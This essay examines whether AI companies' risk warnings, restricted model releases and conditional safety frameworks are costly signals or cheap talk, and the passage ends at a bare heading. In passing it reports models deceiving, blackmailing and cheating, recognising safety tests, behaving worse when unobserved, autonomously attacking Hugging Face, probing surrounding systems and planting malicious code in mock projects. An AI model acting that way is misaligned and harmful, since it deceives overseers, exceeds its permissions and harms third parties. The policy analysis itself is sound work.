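In February 2015, some months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to advertise at the time, though a prospective founder may still want to attract money and staff. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

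OpenAI's safety documents are drier and more exact. Under its April 2025 framework, the company tracks AI's ability to speed up AI research, because new capabilities might then appear faster than people could learn to oversee them. One sign of danger would be a model that for several months produced improvements five times as fast as in 2024. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can at least ask whether a company has reached such a threshold, which they could not do with the blog post.

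The frameworks also make it possible to compare how developers treat loss of control and how they treat manipulation.

| Safety framework | Persuasion or manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | One of four tracked risks | Tracked under "model autonomy" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped | Self-improvement tracked; self-copying and evasion of safeguards under study |
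| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added | Extended to models that might resist correction or shutdown |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Listed, with no capability levels | Listed, with three capability levels |

OpenAI has kept loss of control in every version, although it described most of its 2026 levels for this risk as exploratory too. The more speculative danger has therefore stayed in its plans more consistently. This fits the cheap-talk account, in which future harms are easier to discuss than current ones, but it also fits a sincere belief that losing control of AI would be far worse than a dishonest election campaign.

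*The Adolescence of Technology* is the fullest statement on the subject by the head of a frontier developer. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027. He considers five dangers. The country might have hostile aims, terrorists might hire its citizens, a dictator might control it, its economy might put everyone else out of work, or the speed of change might destabilise the world.

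Amodei rejects two opposite views of the first danger. One is that AI will do only what its makers train it to do. He replies that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and that training a model is more like growing something than building it. The other is that powerful AI will inevitably seize control, usually on the grounds that power helps with almost any goal, so a model that learns to pursue many goals will learn to seek power. Amodei thinks people who hold this view mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his company's research, models seemed to take on a variety of humanlike personalities from the texts they were trained on, and did not pursue one goal single-mindedly.

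He worries that something less predictable could go wrong. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, take a moral principle to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. He does not think any of these is likely in itself, but he argues that a highly capable, autonomous system that nobody can reliably control is dangerous even if nobody can foresee how it will fail. This claim is weaker than saying that doom is inevitable, and much easier to defend.

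Amodei calls the stronger view "doomerism", a term he also applies to "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and by 2025 politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities instead of its risks.

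He names none of these people and offers no evidence that they caused the backlash. Later in the essay he offers a different explanation, that governments have rejected even simple safety measures because AI can earn trillions of dollars a year. If that is right, politicians might have lost interest in the risks even if people had described them soberly.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was "narrowing the window of potential actions" and attacking anyone who spoke too plainly. Amodei's passage is convenient for Anthropic, because building powerful AI carefully looks like the moderate choice between denial and doomerism. In January Amodei also dismissed stopping or even substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable", though in September he called for developers to pace it. Quartz made the complaint more bluntly, calling Amodei's essay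 a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital".

Still, the essay contains admissions that no law required. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that another model behaved worse when researchers made it believe that nobody was evaluating it. He concludes that this makes testing before release much less certain. A company that wanted only to look safe would have little reason to publicise this. But he also points out that other developers' models misbehave in similar ways, which limits the damage to Anthropic. He also repeatedly recommends Claude's "constitution", the statement of values that the company trains it to follow, which Kahn observes is one of the things that distinguish Claude from its competitors.

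By the summer of 2026 the most concrete warnings were about hacking. In June Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved the cyber risks real, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model Astra. Both companies were calling their own models dangerous, not just a future superintelligence, which the cheap-talk account did not lead us to expect. However, defenders also want to buy hacking ability.

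### The harms that developers mention least

Developers rarely discuss what happens to people who use AI too much. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords on a range of harms in the technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. They found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start, while hacking and weapons gained attention in the last two years. Chatbot addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising) received distinctly less attention than the other harms.

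Academic researchers also neglected harms to thinking and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on these harms among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. Two of the papers they found were about addiction and none were about deskilling. They searched only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. The law already covers discrimination and illegal content, and a tester can spot an offensive answer by reading it, whereas dependence develops over many conversations. Companies also have little financial reason to study dependence, because the remedy may be to encourage people to use the product less. They acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception. But the last reason fits companies' incentives well, since a warning about addiction doesn't make a model seem more intelligent, and it concerns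 existing customers.

Their search left out economic and environmental harms, so it can't show whether developers write even less about lost jobs or energy use. It also covered technical documents and not speeches or essays, where the emphasis is different. Amodei organised his essay around five dangers, and discrimination, a main topic of the technical documents, isn't one of them. He mentions addiction, along with suicides and delusions connected with chatbots, in a final section that he calls "a catchall for unknown unknowns", and identifies "normal business incentives" as a possible cause. He gives these harms one paragraph, although they are among the few in the essay that he describes as already visible.

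## Announcing a model while withholding it

A developer can back up a warning about a model by restricting access to it. In a restricted release, a company makes a model available only to selected users and cites the risk as its reason. Anyone who hears of the decision learns that the model is dangerous, and therefore that it is powerful.

OpenAI restricted GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI slowed its Astra model that August. Each case is easier to assess if we know what the company lost by waiting and whether outsiders could check its claim. Rivals' actions also matter, because holding back a model protects few people if a competitor soon sells something similar.

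### GPT-2 and automated disinformation

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model could continue almost any opening sentence for several paragraphs, including that of an invented news story. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It worried that people would use the model to automatically produce misleading news articles, impersonations, spam and abuse.

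Journalists got to try the model before the announcement, and The Guardian's headline was *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators*. Most researchers had to judge it from samples. The most famous sample described a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and OpenAI labeled it as the best of ten attempts. Some researchers complained that the company was spreading alarm about a result they couldn't examine.

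OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then others had published similar models. Two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and in September the software company Salesforce published a text generator slightly larger than GPT-2. The closest restriction to OpenAI's was on Grover, a generator of fake news articles. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first gave its largest version only to people who applied for it.

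When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The copies had not led to a visible wave of propaganda either, so the delay probably prevented little. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" under an approach it had since abandoned. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, objected that GPT-2 had been released just as OpenAI now recommended, in stages, with lessons learned from each one. The fear was more premature than wrong, since within a few years anyone could use a chatbot to write convincing false news.

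OpenAI lost some goodwill by waiting, because researchers expected a laboratory with that name to publish its work. The delay didn't reduce sales, since the company had no commercial product until 2020. A laboratory that did not care about disinformation could have made the same announcement and received the same press coverage.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to release it generally. Fortune had already reported the model's existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model could beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Anthropic's rival Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that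 build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

In the announcement, Anthropic also invoked the race between countries, calling the new hacking abilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". It thus used the same danger to justify both withholding a model from the public and continuing to build better ones.

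Sceptics objected that they had to take the company's word for its claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, quoted one who suspected the claims were "overhyped". The sceptic did not doubt some of the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped it.

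Altman's complaint was about Anthropic's motive. Axios did not make clear what he meant by "fear-based marketing", but Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) connects the phrase to the restriction. Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's approach was like announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He added that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

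The joke is wrong about who pays at first, because the $100 million was the most that Anthropic would give away in free use of the model. Anthropic did intend to sell access after that. Participants would then pay $25 for each million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) they put in and $125 for each million the model produced, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best generally available model in early June.

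OpenAI also restricted access to hacking abilities. According to Claw Times, it had started a pilot programme for vetted security organisations in February, two months before Mythos, with $10 million in credits. Hart's *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only* (2026) reports that Altman also announced a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would go to a select group first. But OpenAI released the ordinary GPT-5.5 widely, and its hacking abilities were close to those of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one simulated attack, after Mythos Preview.

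#### What the checks found

That simulation came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI describes a mock company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

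In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding software flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, though Anthropic had claimed them together. To measure exploitation, the group combined about 15 tests and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people who considered the two models equal had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, while others had relied on tests so easy that both scored near the maximum.

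The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations in May were 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just given away a lot of computing to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones if somebody had paid for the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

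Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", which seems right. Anthropic's claim about exploitation held up well. Its claim about discovery was also true, but the ability it described was perhaps not much of an advance. The sceptic's complaint was fair in April, when hardly anyone outside Anthropic could test the model, but was much weaker by June.

#### The June release

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations. The company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later, it released a model of the same class to everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that this model, Claude Fable 5, passed most requests in risky areas such as hacking and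 biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in these guardrails. Just over a week before the launch, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

The two statements can be reconciled. In the first, Anthropic stressed how hard it was to make safeguards "both strong and precise enough". The safeguards it launched were not very precise, since Penn expected them to block some harmless requests, and imprecise safeguards are much easier to build. Even so, readers of the 2 June announcement would not have expected a general release seven days later. Either Anthropic's confidence rose very quickly or the company knew more about its plans than it disclosed.

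The cost to Anthropic of waiting nine weeks is hard to estimate. Customers who would have paid for Mythos Preview could still buy Anthropic's other models, and some may have gone to OpenAI. The free credits would equal little more than half a day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the company valued them at its own prices rather than at its computing costs. In return, Anthropic got close relations with some of the world's largest software companies and months of discussion about how capable its model was.

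The partners got only a short head start on attackers. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and OpenAI had one in about three months.

### Astra

OpenAI's restriction followed an accident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing acted without human direction to plan and carry out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026).

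Astra had no part in the attack. But on 7 August, OpenAI warned that the new model might have "critical" hacking abilities and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the critical level applies to a model that can attack well-protected systems with little or no human help.

OpenAI gave the news to Axios first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the planned delay. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the office of Representative Ted Lieu, put more weight on recent security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and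 Meta, and also mentioned American lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

#### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also started to monitor its models much more closely during training and testing, which took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

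By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had confirmed the "critical" rating, restarted the large training run and decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. Most users got a version that refused many hacking-related requests. OpenAI reserved the most advanced abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

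Forlini reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI was therefore also trying to sell the abilities it withheld from the public, much as with Mythos. On the other hand, it warned ordinary users that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, and a company interested only in publicity would not choose to annoy its paying customers.

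It is unclear how long OpenAI delayed the release. A spokesperson said "a certain number of weeks", but the company had not published a release date from which outsiders could measure the delay. Rivals responded with general support for slowing down. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development across the industry, and Altman and Musk agreed, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Amodei also promised outside evaluators more access to Anthropic. These responses did not include holding back a particular model, as OpenAI had done.

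#### Whether Astra was as dangerous as OpenAI claimed

Outside tests support the "critical" rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found that Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the company's easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges, Astra succeeded on 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

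AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, without planting a way in for models to find. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had broken into it in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
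| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

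AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models could do for somebody who had removed the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could do with them. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and the network again had no active defenders. AISI has not yet run this test on Anthropic's newest models, so the results do not show how Astra compares with them.

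OpenAI's claim about Astra's behaviour has had less support than its claim about Astra's abilities. The company called it "our most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to stay within its instructions and limits. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs instead of solving its task, and Astra never did. But on 29 September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had invented fake identities and slipped malicious code into mock open-source projects. Both results can be correct, because the two tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, but Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test did not mean that it would behave well everywhere.

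Real attacks are another check on the warnings, though a poor one. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, the month of Astra's release. The agency did not blame Astra. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it pointed to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models, and found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Some of the resold access might be to frontier models, but nothing in the agency's account suggests that a longer delay at OpenAI would have prevented the rise.

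### Which delays look like costly signals

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from announcement to general release | Nearly nine months | Nine weeks, for a model of the same class | Under four weeks |
| Main cost to the developer | Goodwill among researchers | Some lost sales, up to $100 million in free use | Two weeks of training, extra monitoring, a later release |
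| Independent check | Copies of the model within months | AISI in April, Epoch AI in June | Irregular and AISI, after release |
| Similar step by others | Grover, for a time | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Support for slowing down in general |

GPT-2 had the longest delay before release, but its delay is the weakest evidence of concern about safety, because OpenAI had nothing to sell and so lost no sales by waiting. We would expect the same decision from worried researchers and from ambitious ones who wanted attention.

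Anthropic's motive for restricting Mythos Preview is harder to judge. Independent tests confirmed much of what the company claimed about the model, but an accurate description of a powerful product is also good advertising. Anthropic probably gave something up by waiting. But in the invented example of a careful and a careless firm with close rivals, a delay of about two months convinced outsiders only if it brought no publicity, and Mythos brought a great deal. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the delay alone whether Anthropic was being cautious or promoting its model.

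Astra's short release delay and its special access for security customers have the same problem. The pause in training is different because it held up OpenAI's future models as well as Astra, and the company could have advertised Astra's power without it. The pause is the nearest thing to a costly signal in any of the three cases, but there are two reasons for doubt. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, so even a careless developer might have stopped for two weeks to avoid a second attack and possible lawsuits. The account of the pause also comes from OpenAI, and only someone with access to the company's records could confirm it.

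## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI stopped part of its training in August 2026 after its models had attacked another company. Developers also promise restraint in advance, in safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023. Since then, the leading developers have added conditions about each other to their frameworks, so a company's safety promises can now depend on how careful its rivals are.

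### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level had stricter rules against theft and misuse than the one below. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help.

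Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models (the work of making them more capable) or delay their release whenever it could not keep up with the safety rules for their level. In a footnote, it said it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own models added, because counting them could start a race to the bottom. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated May of that year, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

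Anthropic's promise to stop if it couldn't meet its rules for the most dangerous models was less firm than it sounded. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. It had also not yet written the rules for the most dangerous models, those at Level 4 and above.

### The rewrite of February 2026

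On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models. For models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections and expected to meet its own recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommended that developers make a strong case that neither a hostile state nor their own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for such models was security research, complete records of its AI development, better tests and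 published reports. Anthropic said it could not "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

In an appendix, Anthropic set out when it would still delay, but these promises apply only to "highly capable" models. The July 2026 wording defines these as models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whose work plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

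| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival at this level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
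| A careless rival is close behind | Nothing specific | No |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from what Anthropic left out. It is also the situation in which leaders cut their precautions in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the race. Anthropic has to match its competitors' safety only if it has "strong evidence" about all those at the frontier, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release it from that promise. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

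In April, after readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It called the addition a clarification, which is fair, since any company is free to stop its own work. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require a pause. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December.

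Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances must let outside experts review it and publish their criticism. Since late April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, has had to approve the reviewers. But in July Anthropic narrowed access to the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200, because some of the information was so sensitive.

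### Reasons and reactions

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on many developers. It argued that if one paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic also reported that its tests had not shown clearly whether its models were dangerous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they end. Anthropic found it hard to persuade governments and rivals to act on evidence like this. It could have kept its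 old promise by writing rules for Levels 4 and 5 that were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's candour about easy rules counts in its favour. But unclear test results are a reason for better tests or more caution, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. Only the argument about careless competitors explains why its promises should depend on what rivals do.

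Goldman said the change meant Anthropic would no longer hold back a new model simply because it didn't know how to make it safe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* attributed the change to the race and quoted Anthropic's promise to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", which applies only when Anthropic is ahead.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was only the most striking example, because it had talked so much about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race because, in his view, they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

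GovAI feared that rivals would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse, but still preferred honesty to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". A promise that a company is going to break gives false reassurance. But a public promise is valuable largely because backing out of it is embarrassing. By withdrawing its promise before any model had tested it, Anthropic accepted some embarrassment early and avoided possibly much worse consequences later.

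### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had made a similar allowance ten months earlier. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

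Google DeepMind's condition is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry, arguing that they do much less good if only some developers adopt them. It said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause has one advantage over Anthropic's because it requires the company to announce that it is lowering its standards. Its weakness is that it relies on a judgement about added risk. In an invented example, one careless company's model creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster, and each further model with only slightly better safeguards adds one percentage point. Any single developer could call its own contribution small, but if five developers reason this way, the risk doubles to 10 percent. Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to rule out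 this reasoning.

In its 2018 Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI instead treated a rival's progress as a reason to leave the race. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In the terms of Armstrong and his co-authors, OpenAI was promising little enmity.

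But OpenAI decides which projects count as safety-conscious, and it seems very unlikely to include its closest competitor, Anthropic. In the memo that leaked in early 2026, Amodei called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies", and the two men had recently refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit. OpenAI also wrote the Charter before it had anything to sell, and it would struggle to meet its present computing commitments if it helped another company win.

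### Can a conditional promise restrain anyone?

The case for conditional safety promises builds on Anthropic's argument about careless competitors. When a careful developer stops alone, governments also lose an adviser with direct experience of the most capable systems, and total risk can rise even though that developer now contributes less to it. A conditional promise avoids this, and it can encourage cooperation because each company knows that the others will hold back if it does.

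If two developers each promise to pause provided that the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or neither does. Getting both to pause takes something else, such as a law, an agreement or a company willing to go first. In all these frameworks, the developer that made the promise also decides whether the condition has been met, using whatever information its rivals choose to reveal.

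The argument also assumes that the company does more good than harm by keeping up with careless rivals. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's example makes up for the extra speed.

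Amodei also makes a promise in his essay that does not mention rivals. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is stronger than anything in the February policy, but outsiders cannot check whether the condition has been met, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

The same essay announced that Anthropic would go first, on a small scale. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the delay was proactive, not a response to an incident.

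Nothing in the appendix appears to have required this delay, since Anthropic had no clear lead. So a company can hold back alone even if it will not commit to doing so. But six weeks is not long, and the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution, but they evidently did not punish it.

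### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic also stood alone in the week of the February rewrite, when it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude in response. Hours later, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal to supply models for classified networks.

Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses but was not refusing military work in general. Goldman summarises a *Washington Post* report that a targeting system built by Palantir used Claude to help identify and prioritise targets during American operations in Iran. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said OpenAI's agreement allowed a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of American citizens. OpenAI had removed explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024, so it had fewer restrictions of its own to give up.

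Anthropic's refusal brought the terms of military contracts into public debate, and within days Claude was at the top of Apple's App Store download chart. The race to the top depends on rewards of this kind, although a few days of downloads may be worth much less than the business from the government and defence contractors that Anthropic stood to lose. The Pentagon also quickly found another supplier, which can be used to argue that restraint by one company is useless.

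Anthropic accepted this loss in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause alone. The two decisions may be consistent, because a developer that turns away a customer loses money but can keep building better models, while one that stops development for long may lose its place at the frontier, and with it the influence that Anthropic says justifies its existence.

### How outsiders score the promises

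A safety promise can also depend on rivals through the models it covers. In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including on outside testing, protection against theft and research into social risks. These applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company behind the leader could release its best model yet without the commitments covering it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

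*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers checked each of the 16 companies against them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

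The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have been careful, because the companies had promised to secure their weights, not to publish how they did so, and there are good reasons to keep some of the details secret. Some signatories also develop few models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The scores also don't measure what the promises changed, because companies may have done many of these things anyway.

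The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 relies more on expert judgement. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mainly from public material, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry scored lowest on safety against existential risk.

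The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". It is unclear from the index whether the other companies were following Anthropic's retreat, as GovAI had feared, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already introduced conditions about rivals in 2025.

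The panel is not neutral. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and the reviewers include prominent researchers, such as Stuart Russell, who are seriously worried about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the grades penalise companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that customers can add their own safety controls and outsiders can examine the models. These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check in Anthropic's case by comparing the old and new policies.

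Despite this record, the White House again relied on voluntary promises in its September 2026 accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, board oversight and audits. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

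### What California law adds

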